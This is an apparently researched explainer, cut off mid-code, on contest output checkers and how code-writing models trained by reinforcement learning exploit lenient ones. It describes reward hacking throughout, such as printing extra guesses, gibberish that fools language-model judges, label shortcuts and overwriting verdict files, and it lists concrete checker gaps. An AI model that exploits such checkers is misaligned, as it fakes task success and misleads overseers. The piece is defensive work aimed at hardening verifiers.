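# Output checkers that accept wrong answers: how code-writing models exploit them and how to make them strict

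## What an output checker does and how its mistakes become reward

An output checker, which contest organisers also call a special judge, is a program that decides whether another program's output is correct. In a programming contest, the system runs each submitted program on a set of test inputs, and the checker decides whether each output answers the problem. More recently, developers of large language models have used the same kind of system to train models to write code by reinforcement learning. The model writes many programs, the system scores them, and training makes programs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The checker's decision becomes the reward, so the model can learn to produce any wrong output that the checker accepts.

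For many problems, checking the output is trivial. If the task is to add two numbers, the problem setters store the sum and the system compares the program's output with that text. This method fails when a problem has several right answers, and *CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the contest platform Codeforces. Given a string, the program must pick two positions (possibly the same one twice), copy the letter at one over the letter at the other, and print the result. The aim is a string with as few distinct rearrangements as possible. The string "abc" has six rearrangements if left unchanged, and three if the program overwrites any letter with a different one. The six possible results of such a change (bbc, cbc, aac, acc, aba and abb) are equally right, and the problem statement asks for any of them. A system that had stored only "abb" would reject the other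 five.

Storing all six would work for this input, but other problems have too many valid answers to store. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of topological sorting, where the program must list the nodes of a directed graph in an order that respects every arrow. A graph with n nodes can have up to n! such orders, which for 20 nodes is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The judging system therefore has to check the printed order against the arrows. *AutoCode* (2025), which is about using language models as problem setters, gives two simpler reasons for a checker. Decimal answers are right if they fall within some tolerance, such as 10⁻⁶, and some problems accept either "YES" or "Yes".

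### Three inputs and a verdict

According to Zlobober (2015), in *[testlib] Checkers*, a guide for problem setters on Codeforces, a checker conventionally takes three files: the test input, the submitted output (everything the judged program printed on that test) and the jury answer (what the setters' own solution printed on the same test). The contest system Kattis supplies its checkers with the same three. The checker needs the test input to check, for example, that a path in the submitted output exists in the graph. It needs the jury answer because it usually cannot compute the best possible value itself, which would require solving the problem again.

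The checker returns one of five verdicts listed in Zlobober's guide: correct, wrong answer, presentation error (the output breaks the required format), partially correct with a score, and fail. When the guide came out, Codeforces already counted presentation errors as wrong answers because the two are hard to tell apart. "Fail", which could more plainly be called "judge error", is the only verdict that isn't a judgment of the contestant. It means that the checker hit an internal error, the jury's answer is wrong, or the contestant found a better answer than the jury did.

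A small problem adapted from Zlobober is enough to show most of what can go wrong in a checker. The program receives a connected graph whose edges have weights and must find the heaviest simple path (one that visits no vertex twice) between two given vertices. It prints the weight of the path, the number of vertices on it, and the path. The original asks only for the last two; the printed weight is an addition. The test input, with notes on the right, is this:

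```
4 5      four vertices, five edges
1 2 4    edge 1-2, weight 4
2 4 2    edge 2-4, weight 2
1 4 4    edge 1-4, weight 4
1 3 5    edge 1-3, weight 5
3 4 3    edge 3-4, weight 3
1 4      start at vertex 1, finish at vertex 4
```

Three simple paths lead from 1 to 4. The direct edge weighs 4, the route through vertex 2 weighs 6, and the route through vertex 3 weighs 8, so the only correct output for this graph is `8 3 1 3 4`. If edge 2-4 weighed 4 instead of 2, `8 3 1 2 4` would also be correct. The problem needs a checker because some graphs have more than one correct output. A sound checker reads the graph from the test input, follows the printed path edge by edge from start to finish, adds up the weights, and compares the total with both the weight the program printed and the jury's 8.

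### How often a problem needs one

Wang and colleagues say that about a quarter of Codeforces problems have several valid answers. Quan and colleagues picked 100 problems at random and found that 30 needed a special judge. With a sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 22% to 40%, so the two figures are consistent.

The largest count gives a lower share, 14.57%. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleBox*, a system for running and judging code during training, had a language model read the descriptions of 34,757 Python problems, and it marked about 5,060 as needing a checker. Of those, 78.26% allow several outputs and 21.74% need a numerical tolerance. The share may be lower because the collection mixes Codeforces problems with problems from other sites, and the count is only as accurate as the model's reading of the descriptions. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026)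 reports a similar share in a much smaller set, where six of 39 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (about 15%) needed a custom checker.

Between about a seventh and a third of contest problems have several correct answers, depending on the source. Zheng and colleagues ran the reference solutions for the problems that their model had marked as having several correct answers, and 59.01% failed an exact comparison with the stored output, although they were correct. The same team trained the model Qwen3-8B on about 1,200 such problems. Its score on one version of the LiveCodeBench coding test was 25.09% before training, 27.24% after training with exact comparison as the reward, and 33.15% after training with checkers written by a language model. The case for a checker therefore looks solid on problems with several correct answers. When the team trained on a broader set of 26,000 problems,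 the checkers' advantage shrank to between one and two points on tests of 279 and 170 problems, which could easily be noise.

### Two kinds of error and two rates

A checker can reject a correct output (a false rejection) or accept a wrong one (a false acceptance). Much of the literature calls these "false negatives" and "false positives". *CodeHacker* (2026), which uses a language model to attack contest judging, describes the checker as too strict in the first case and too permissive in the second.

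Two rates summarise how well a judging system evaluates whole programs. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct submissions that it accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect submissions that it rejects. Neither means much alone, since a system that rejects everything has a perfect TNR. Wang and colleagues ran 1.72 million submissions of known correctness on the tests of CodeContests, a widely used training set. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems they examined, the tests rejected nearly every submission, correct or not (TPR at most 10%, TNR at least 90%). They blame invalid test inputs for part of this and the lack of checkers for the rest.

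When a checker is so strict that it rejects correct answers, the mistake is easy to notice because nobody can solve the problem. Accepting wrong answers is a harder mistake to notice, and reinforcement learning makes it worse.

### From verdict to reward

The model being trained is called the policy, and each program it writes for a problem during training is called a rollout. The judging system runs the rollout on every test, calls the checker once per test, and turns the verdicts into a numerical reward. According to *RefineRL* (2026), the standard reward is 1 if the program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise; Wang and colleagues used +1 and −1. *RefineRL* itself proposes partial credit, equal to the square of the fraction of tests the program passes before its first failure, so a program that passes the first nine of ten tests and fails the last earns 0.81.

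The number matters only by comparison. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several rollouts for the same problem and gives each an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

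Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a hard problem and all eight are wrong. If the checker rejects them all, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy does not change. If the checker accepts one by mistake, that attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38 each. The update then makes the policy more likely to write the wrong program that was accepted.

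Now suppose one of the eight is correct and the checker mistakenly rejects it. All the rewards are equal again and nothing happens. The policy has lost a chance to learn, which is a real cost on hard problems where correct programs are rare, but it has not learned anything false. (If other rollouts in the group are correct and the checker accepts them, the rejected one ends up below average, and the policy drifts away from it. It drifts towards programs that also solve the problem, so this is mostly a nuisance.)

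This asymmetry is easy to miss in summary statistics. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) combines the two errors into one index, J = TPR − FPR, where FPR, the false positive rate, is 1 − TNR. In its analysis, training improves the policy when J is positive and degrades it when J is negative. The index gives equal weight to a point of false acceptance and a point of false rejection, which is reasonable for the case the paper models, where errors are random. But a checker is an ordinary program, and its errors usually depend on what the output looks like. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, calls such errors systematic and concludes that the harm depends less on how often an error occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it.

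When a program is rewarded only for passing every test, random and systematic checker errors have very different effects. Suppose a problem has 25 tests, the average in the smallest version of CodeContests+. If the checker accepted wrong outputs at random, one time in ten, a program that was wrong on every test would pass them all with probability 0.1²⁵, which is effectively zero. If the checker instead accepts any wrong output of a certain form, a program that always prints that form passes all 25 tests every time. Adding tests therefore reduces the chance that random errors let a wrong program through, but it doesn't stop a program that exploits a systematic error.

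A measured TNR also depends on the wrong programs used to measure it. Human contestants are trying to solve the problem, so few of them will happen to produce an odd string that the checker wrongly accepts, and a checker with a serious flaw can score 99.9% on their submissions. A policy under training writes different programs, and these change with every update. Once the policy starts to favour the odd string, the TNR on its programs falls, even though the checker is unchanged. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports training runs that collapsed even though the rate of false acceptance was very low at the start.

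### Lenient checkers, weak tests and tampering

A wrong program can get full reward even when the checker makes no mistake, but the literature often calls every wrong program that gets full reward a "false positive". Gupta and Joshi, for example, treat checkers and test suites as a single point where errors enter training, and a policy's power to alter the judging system as a separate one. Splitting the cases further helps anyone who has to repair the system, because the repairs have little in common. The path problem shows the split fairly clearly.

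A lenient checker accepts wrong outputs. For example, a program prints `8 2 1 4`, claiming a weight of 8 for a path whose only edge weighs 4, and the checker passes it even though the three files contain everything needed to reject it.

Weak tests never make a bad program produce a wrong output. For example, always moving along the heaviest edge to an unvisited vertex is a bad algorithm, but on the graph above, a program that does this goes from 1 to 3 to 4 and prints `8 3 1 3 4`, which the checker correctly accepts. If edge 2-4 had a weight of 6, the best path would be 1-2-4 with a weight of 10, but the program would still print 8. If no test contains such a graph, the bad algorithm gets the full reward.

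Weak tests have had more attention than lenient checkers, and for longer. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced CodeContests, estimated that generating extra tests and filtering out poorly covered problems cut the dataset's false positive rate from 62% to 4%. Even so, Quan and colleagues note, citing AlphaCode's website, that about 42% of the solutions that pass those tests may still be too slow. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines false positives that arise from a test suite in actual use, rather than ones that researchers inject for an experiment.

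A program that tampers with the judging system by overwriting the file where it records verdicts does not have to print a path. A policy with that kind of access can come to depend on it almost completely. Gupta and Joshi report that in Wu's experiment with the model Phi-4-mini, the rate of such hacking reached 99.9% while the model truly solved 1.2% of its problems.

More and better test inputs deal with weak tests, and isolating the judged program from the judging system deals with tampering, but neither fixes a lenient checker. A program that prints a real path with a false weight will still pass the new tests, even in a strict sandbox, until someone changes the checker.

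## How training finds the wrong outputs a checker accepts

Training samples programs from the policy and reinforces whichever ones score above the rest of their group, so a wrong output that the checker accepts only has to turn up once by accident. The policy does not search for flaws in the checker as a human attacker would. The effect of an accepted wrong output depends on how the training method turns verdicts into updates, which for GRPO can be calculated by hand.

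### From one lucky output to a habit

In the previous section's group of eight, where the checker accepts one wrong program, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, which is where the advantages of +2.65 and −0.38 come from. More generally, if the checker accepts k programs in a group of G, and k is neither 0 nor G, the advantage formula reduces to

$$A_{\text{accepted}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{rejected}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

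For groups of eight this gives:

| Programs accepted | Advantage of each accepted program | Advantage of each rejected program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | (none) |

GRPO pushes harder towards a success when successes are rarer. This helps when the rare success is a correct solution to a hard problem, but GRPO reinforces an equally rare exploit just as strongly because it earns the same reward. Much of the push comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Gupta and Joshi mention a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves this division out, so the lone accepted program would get an advantage of 0.875 instead of 2.65. The first push towards the exploit would be weaker, but it would still be there.

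The lower rows of the table show why the exploit is hard to train away. If seven of the eight programs use the exploit and the eighth is an honest attempt that fails, the honest attempt gets an advantage of −2.65. Once all eight use the exploit, every advantage is zero, so the reward does nothing to move the policy away from it.

If the policy produces the exploit in 1% of its rollouts on a problem, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. A training step that covers 64 such problems would include about five of these groups. At a frequency of 0.1%, there would be about one every two steps, and at 10%, more than half of the groups would contain the exploit. While the exploit is rare, doubling its frequency roughly doubles the number of groups that contain it, and so roughly doubles how strongly training reinforces it. Its frequency therefore looks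 flat for a long time before it rises steeply.

These effects are strongest on problems that the policy cannot solve, because only exploits earn a reward there. On a problem that the policy solves about half of the time, a group might hold four correct programs, one exploit and three failures. The five accepted programs get +0.77 each, so the exploit gets less than a third of the advantage it gets when it is the only accepted program, and the correct programs get four fifths of the total. If the group holds seven correct programs and one exploit, all eight are accepted and every advantage is zero.

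*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* counted such groups in training runs that used weak unit tests as the reward. Depending on the model, 11.9% to 13.9% of the groups with at least one passing program had no passing program that was correct. On tasks where every passing sample from the untrained model had been wrong, only 14.9% of the groups with mixed rewards contained a correct solution, compared with 98.8% on tasks with no measured leak.

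An exploit can also spread between problems, because the policy uses the same weights for every problem. If many checkers come from the same template and skip the same check, an update that reinforces the exploit on one problem should make it more likely on the others. If only one checker has the flaw, training can reinforce the exploit only when that problem comes up, which may happen just a few times in a large training set.

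### Random errors and errors a policy can aim at

The picture is different when the checker's mistakes are random, meaning that they depend on whether the output is correct and on nothing else about it. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong output and ρ⁻ the chance that it rejects a correct one. Gupta and Joshi write the average reward of an output whose true reward is r* (1 or 0) as

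$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^{+} + (1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-})\,r^*$$

With ρ⁺ = 0.2 and ρ⁻ = 0.1, wrong programs earn 0.2 on average and correct ones earn 0.9. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant 0.2 and leaves a gap of 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. This gap is the index J from the previous section. Training still moves the policy towards correct programs, but the signal is weaker, and no kind of wrong program earns more on average than any other. With a systematic error, one kind of wrong program earns 1 every time, and the policy can move towards it.

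Egashira and colleagues compared the two kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Their verifier was a program that compared the final answer with the true value. They added flaws to it one at a time and measured real performance with an unflawed copy. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with four rollouts per problem. The table shows the share of single attempts at new problems that were correct after training. Before training, with the sampling settings used in training, this share was 20.6% for Qwen and 16.2% for OLMo.

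| What the verifier wrongly accepts | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered scores by three to six points, and accepting everything with the word "python" in it made the model's performance collapse. Such keyword rules imitate a weakness of language models used as judges, and few people would write one into a program. The 10% tolerance is much closer to what a carelessly written output checker for decimal answers might allow. Both models trained with it ended well above where they started but 16 to 39 points below clean training. By about step 50, nearly all of the policy's remaining wrong answers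 fell within the tolerance, so almost every rollout earned full reward and the policy had little left to learn from.

Why did "Certainly" cause a plateau and "python" a collapse? The policy did not simply drop the keyword into otherwise normal answers. For "Certainly" it opened with the word and then did the sum properly. For "python" it wrote something that looked like code, followed by a made-up result. To measure the difference, Egashira and colleagues took the outputs that contain a phrase and averaged the advantages that an exact verifier would have given them. This "conditional advantage" is positive if outputs with the phrase are correct more often than their neighbours. They then repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases, one training run for each, and four of these show the pattern:

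| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

"Reason step by" appears in the prompt, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt without giving an answer. "Let me verify" had a similarly poor association with correct answers but was half as common, and it faded, probably because correct answers increased faster. A program that prints a string to fool its checker doesn't try to solve the problem, so it belongs with the phrases in the bottom half of the table. The exploit may fade on problems the policy often solves correctly, but on problems it never solves, there are no correct programs to displace the exploit.

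Some of the other flaws in this study did little damage. When "python" earned the false reward only half of the time, the policy did not exploit it, and training was close to normal. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the flaw had no effect. A verifier that accepted any answer of a certain length mostly just slowed training down, because the policy had trouble producing answers of that length. Flaws in code checkers are also harder to exploit when the reward requires passing every test, because a flaw that works on only some of a problem's tests earns no reward unless the program passes the rest legitimately.

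A verifier with a lower error rate can still train a worse model. Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance so that it covered only values on one side of the true answer. The verifier then accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but the models trained with it were worse, apparently because the reward consistently pushed their answers to that side.

They also tried using the exact verifier on some of the steps. Using it on every tenth step was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to give correct answers alongside it.

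Random errors mostly slow learning, but they sometimes also lower a model's final performance. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on the mathematics test MATH-500, against 75.85% with clean rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. In a different training setup, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. For code, Gupta and Joshi report that Rad and colleagues ran two trainings with the same J of 0.3. The run finished at 14.6 when most of the errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

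### Programs that check the wrong property

The flaws above are artificial, but *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a program verifier whose weakness comes from an ordinary design choice. Each task describes some trains and the cars they pull, says which trains go east and which go west, and asks for a logical rule that explains the difference. For example, if train0 has a red car and goes east while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is that trains with a red car go east. The verifier runs the submitted rule and checks that it labels every train correctly.

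A policy can pass this check without finding any rule, by outputting that train0 goes east. The label is right, so the verifier accepts the answer. Helff and colleagues built a stricter verifier that renames all the trains and cars before checking the answer, so that a list of the old names fails while a real rule still works.

They trained two copies of the model Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one with each verifier, and scored each copy with both verifiers. In the run with the lenient verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the lenient score kept rising while the strict score stalled, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the run with the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero. This is only one pair of runs in one kind of task, but it is the closest of the training experiments here to an output checker with a missing check, because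 the lenient verifier ran exactly as written and its flaw was an omission.

The same team looked for this shortcut in finished models. Across all the models, they counted 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels of their benchmark and 458 in the ten harder ones, which fits the arithmetic about hard problems. GPT-5-mini took none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Outsiders can't tell what caused the shortcuts in OpenAI's models because they don't know what verifiers OpenAI used in training. Olmo's results are easier to interpret because its training recipe is public. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took no shortcuts, and its successor, which had longer reinforcement learning, took 13 in 1,000 tasks.

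A missing check also caused the failure in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026). The policy, a model with 4 billion parameters, had to cite the features of a request that explained why an access-control system had allowed or blocked it. There are ten features and only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out the exact set of reasons each time. The team could therefore train the policy with a flawed verifier and also score every rollout with a perfect one.

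One flawed verifier rewarded explanations that cited enough features to settle the decision, and did not penalise extra ones. The policy learned to add unnecessary features, so it might cite eight where three were enough. The flawed verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 before training to 0.667. Two runs with the exact verifier averaged 0.871. The policy also added unnecessary features under another verifier that ignored them, though that verifier scored the rest differently. An output checker that only confirms that required items are present could be exploited in the same way.

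Other verifier faults in the same study did no measurable harm, or harm of a different kind. When the team deleted one rule from the verifier's copy of the access-control system, two runs still finished at 0.875 and 0.840, level with the exact verifier. The faulty verifier's scores were often too low, but it still ranked better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO-style training uses little besides the ranking. A verifier that checked only the final "allow" or "block" gave the policy little to learn from. The policy nearly always got that word right, so rewards did not differ in 137 of the 150 training steps. When the verifier randomly misread each of the ten features 15% of the time, which disturbs about 80% of all explanations, the runs finished below their starting point.

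The evidence that the padding lowers the true score looks solid, but the size of the loss is much less certain and could be anything from negligible to serious. The team repeated the experiment on a second implementation with different models and settings. In all ten repeat runs, the policy finished with a lower true score than the exact verifier gave it, and in seven the difference was more than twice its standard error. But the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and five planned attempts to explain the discrepancy failed.

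### Judges that are language models

A language model that acts as judge has no fixed list of checks, so its weak spots are harder to predict. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, used such judges in mathematics training. A rule-based program first compared the policy's answer with the stored one. If the program rejected the answer, a small language model then judged it. The team periodically had GPT-4o regrade 1,000 sampled problems and used its grades as a proxy for the truth, after finding that it agreed closely with human graders.

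The team fine-tuned one of the judges, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to grade answers. On a fixed set of examples, the tuning raised the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers that the judge accepted from 49% to 62%. When this judge supplied the reward in training, the reward jumped after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's assessment fell steeply. The policy had started to answer with a single character such as "{", or with long stretches of gibberish, which the judge marked as correct.

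The other verifiers in the study showed no sign of being exploited during training. The reward from the rule-based program stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment throughout, but the program rejected an average of 14% of correct answers because of how they were written. Adding the untuned version of the small judge recovered some of those answers and raised the best average test score from 55.0 to 57.3. Yet when the team attacked this judge directly, meaningless symbols fooled it 23.6% of the time. The team guesses that the policy was too weak to find this flaw during training. A judge trained to return only a verdict, with no written reasoning, resisted nearly all the attacks, and its reward during training stayed within 0.004 of the reference.

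Gupta and Joshi report two further collapses with model judges. In one, 94.26% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", an opening that the judge tended to accept. In the other, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers. By contrast, Arunkumar and colleagues replaced part of their verifier with a language model and finished at 0.865, no worse than with the exact verifier. However, this was a single run, and the judge's rankings happened to be good.

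Many practical verifiers combine exact checks with grading by a language model. The verifier in *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a simulated smartphone, compares rigid fields such as identifiers exactly and uses a language model to grade free text. It agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 attempts, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. An agent in training still learned to overwhelm the verifier with code-like strings. This is consistent with the verifier's high accuracy because an ordinary sample of attempts contains few such strings, while a policy that earns reward for them produces many.

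The experiments with model judges matter to people building output checkers mainly if a language model gives the verdict during training. If a language model wrote the checker beforehand and an ordinary program does the judging, there is no model for gibberish to confuse, and the danger is a missing or sloppy check like the one in the train experiment.

### A leak that training did not widen

The best evidence that false acceptances can be fairly harmless comes from code. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python tasks with two versions of the reward. One used each task's original tests, about three on average, and the other used about a hundred automatically generated tests. All other settings were the same, including groups of eight, 400 steps and five repetitions. The main comparison and its pass mark were fixed in writing before the runs.

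About 15% of the programs rewarded under the original tests were false acceptances, meaning that they failed the larger test suites. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On new tasks, the model trained with the larger suites scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained with the original tests (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). The share of false acceptances barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. Two other small models also showed no growth in this share, even in further runs of 800 steps, though one model had too few runs to rule out a modest rise.

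The arithmetic at the start of this section seems to predict growth, but there was none, partly because the larger test suites also contain errors. The study checked all 2,821 apparent false acceptances from the main model and could confirm a real bug in only 47.57%. Many of the others were acceptable programs that a generated test had wrongly failed. The real bugs were ordinary mistakes that the untrained models already made and the weak tests missed. On the task with the biggest persistent leak, the 55 confirmed wrong programs were all different from each other, so the policy had no single trick to converge on.

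This study dealt with weak tests, and its result may not carry over to a lenient checker. A checker that accepts a particular malformed output gives the model a trick it can repeat, which these tests did not. But if exploiting the flaw takes an odd output, that output may be so rare at the start of training that no rollout ever produces it. The study covers only short tasks and models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model trained for longer would have more chances to find such a flaw.

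### No reported case with an output checker

None of these studies describes a code-writing policy that learned to exploit a per-problem output checker during training, and none of the 16 training experiments that Gupta and Joshi tabulate includes one. The closest cases in code involve evaluation programs that the policy could overwrite, which is tampering. In one experiment, only two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone.

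However, in a run of that size, training with the model-written checkers of Zheng and colleagues still worked better than training with exact comparison, whatever flaws the checkers had.

The argument that a lenient output checker will be exploited rests on the arithmetic and on experiments with other program verifiers, chiefly those with the trains and the padded explanations. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it is narrow. Gupta and Joshi note that 44 of the 46 studies in their review that train a policy use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

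The absence of a reported case is less reassuring than it sounds, because an exploited run is hard to recognise from the reward alone. In the train experiment, the lenient verifier's reward curve kept rising, as it would have if the model had been learning well. Helff and colleagues saw the problem only because a stricter verifier also scored the same outputs. Training runs rarely have a second, stricter checker, which is one reason to look for exploitable defects before training begins, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does.

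## Reading the whole output: unread endings, extra tokens and oversized files

One of the easiest defects to find before training is output that the checker never reads. Consider a checker for the path problem that reads the submitted output token by token, a token being a run of characters with no white space in it. It reads the weight 8, the vertex count 3 and three vertices, confirms that 1-3-4 is a real path of weight 8, and returns "correct". It accepts `8 3 1 3 4`, as it should, but it also accepts these:

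```
8 3 1 3 4 6 3 1 2 4
8 3 1 3 4 1 1 1 1 1
8 3 1 3 4 checked 3 paths, best weight 8
```

The problem asks for one path and nothing else, so all three outputs are wrong. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) would reject them, because its *Judging Notes* forbid any extra output, including debugging prints.

Trailing tokens do fairly little harm on this problem, because the printed count fixes where the answer ends and the answer up to that point still has to be right. Training neither rewards nor penalizes the extra text, so the trained model may write programs that a real contest would reject for printing leftover debugging text.

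The harm is greater when the program has to work out where the answer ends. Suppose the task is to print all primes up to n in increasing order, and the checker reads only as many numbers as the jury answer contains. A program that ignores n and prints the first 10,000 primes passes every test with n up to 100,000 and gets full reward without working out where to stop.

### Several answers in one output

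A program can also print several candidate answers. Whether it gains from this depends on which of them the checker credits:

| Submitted output | First answer counts | Last answer counts | Any answer counts | Whole output must be one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `8 3 1 3 4`, then `6 3 1 2 4` | accepted | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| `6 3 1 2 4`, then `8 3 1 3 4` | rejected | accepted | accepted | rejected |
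| `8 3 1 3 4`, then `done` | accepted | accepted | accepted | rejected |

A checker that reads only the first answer, or only the last, still limits the program to one guess. Accepting a correct answer anywhere in the output is much worse, because each extra guess can only help. A program could list every path from 1 to 4 without working out which is heaviest. On a yes-or-no problem it could print "YES NO", and if the answer is a whole number from 0 to 100, it could print all 101. These programs pass every test, so the policy gets more reward when its programs print more guesses.

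Rules that credit the last answer are common in math training, where the system grades the model's own written response. Oumi, a library for training models, has reward code for an arithmetic puzzle that keeps only the last line of the response and takes the last tagged answer in that line. The judges in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) received the last non-empty boxed answer or, if there was no box, the last 1,000 characters. The strings that the study used to fool its judges reached them as raw text from responses without a box.

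Such rules make sense for a model's response, which usually contains intermediate results. In a small comparison of extraction rules, *In open RLVR improvement depends on the instrument* found that taking the last number had an F1 score of 0.938, compared with 0.813 for a more lenient rule and 0.473 for a strict one. F1 penalises both missed answers and wrongly credited ones. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a program's output, because a program can do its intermediate work without printing it. A program that needs to print notes can send them to standard error, a separate channel that contest systems usually ignore.

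Extra text is even riskier if a language model reads it. An agent overwhelmed the verifier of Froger and colleagues by putting code-like strings into actions that changed something, on search tasks where a correct attempt needed only one such action. The team stopped the exploit by adding a general check on the style of the text.

### How checkers come to skip text

The simplest cause of an unread ending is a call that reads only one line. If a Python checker calls `readline()` once and judges the result, it never reads anything after the first line.

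Another cause is searching the output for the answer, usually so that the checker accepts programs that print "The answer is 8". The Python test `"8" in output` is true for that sentence, but also for "18" and "1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8".

Comparing outputs line by line can have a less obvious flaw. Tizkova's *How Hugging Face Is Using E2B to Replicate DeepSeek-R1* includes the reward code for competitive programming from Open R1, a project to reproduce the training of the model DeepSeek-R1. The code splits the submitted output and the stored answer into lines, pairs them with Python's `zip` function and compares each pair. `zip` stops at the end of the shorter list, so a program that prints only a correct first line passes the test. Contest problems often put many cases into one test file and ask for one line per case, so this comparison would give full credit to a program that solves only the first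 case. If the path problem asked for the weight, the count and the path on separate lines, printing only `8` would pass.

Extra lines can pass as well. The code strips white space from the ends of the submitted output but not from the stored answer. If the stored answer ends with a line break, splitting it leaves an empty last line, which `zip` pairs with the first extra line of the submitted output. The program then has to print one blank line before its extra text. Comparing the number of lines would catch the extra text, but it would also reject correct outputs whenever the stored answer ended with a line break, unless the checker stripped both texts first.

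The code still needs a proper validator, according to one of its comments, and Tizkova reports no model exploiting the gap. But the reward was the share of tests passed, so exploiting the gap could raise a program's reward even if it worked on only some of the tests.

### The end check in testlib

The C++ library testlib, which Zlobober's guide uses, checks for leftover text automatically. In the source code by Mirzayanov (version 0.9.40), a checker gives its verdict by calling a function named `quit`, or a variant such as `quitf` that leads to it. The function then does the following:

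1. If the verdict is a rejection or a judge error, it leaves the verdict alone.
2. If the verdict is "correct", "partially correct" or a number of points, it skips any white space in the submitted output and checks whether the file has ended.
3. If any text remains, it changes the verdict to "wrong output format" and reports extra information in the file.

A checker may accept outputs in several branches, and the test covers all of them because it sits inside `quit`. If a checker finishes without calling `quit`, the library reports a failure.

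Zlobober gives a bad and a good sample checker for the path problem. Neither contains code to check for the end of the output, because `quitf` does that. A person or language model that translates the good checker into Python line by line will produce one that looks complete but doesn't check for the end of the output.

The library makes an exception for interactors, programs that exchange messages with the submitted program while it runs. This is probably because an interactor looking for the end of the output might have to wait until the submitted program closed it. An interactor can record the exchange in a file for an ordinary checker to judge afterwards. Otherwise, its author has to decide when the exchange should end and reject any output after that.

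The source also has a gap. It marks the end of a file with the number 255, which is also a possible byte value. The two stay distinct when a checker opens a file by name on a typical PC processor. When the library reads from standard input, however, it treats a byte of value 255 as the end of the file, and the end check passes no matter what follows. The same should happen with named files on Linux machines with ARM processors, where C++ normally treats characters as unsigned. The gap is minor because a program still needs a correct answer before that byte, but it is easy to test for.

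### Doing the same in Python

Python has no such library built in, so a Python checker needs its own code to account for the whole file. *Batch checker*, a page for problem setters, shows a minimal version for a task that asks for N positive integers with a given sum. The checker reads one line of integers, then reads the rest of the file, strips the white space and rejects the output if anything is left. This catches extra output, but because the checker reads the integers from a single line, it also rejects answers spread over two lines, even when the problem allows them.

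Reading by tokens avoids this. In the sketch below, `reject` and `finish` stand for functions that end the checker with a verdict:

```python
LIMIT = 8 * 1024 * 1024               # 8 MB

class Output:
    def __init__(self, filename):
        with open(filename, "rb") as f:
            data = f.read(LIMIT + 1)  # one byte more than allowed
        if len(data) > LIMIT:
            reject("output too large")
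        self.tokens = data.split()
        self.pos = 0

    def next(self):
        if self.pos == len(self.tokens):
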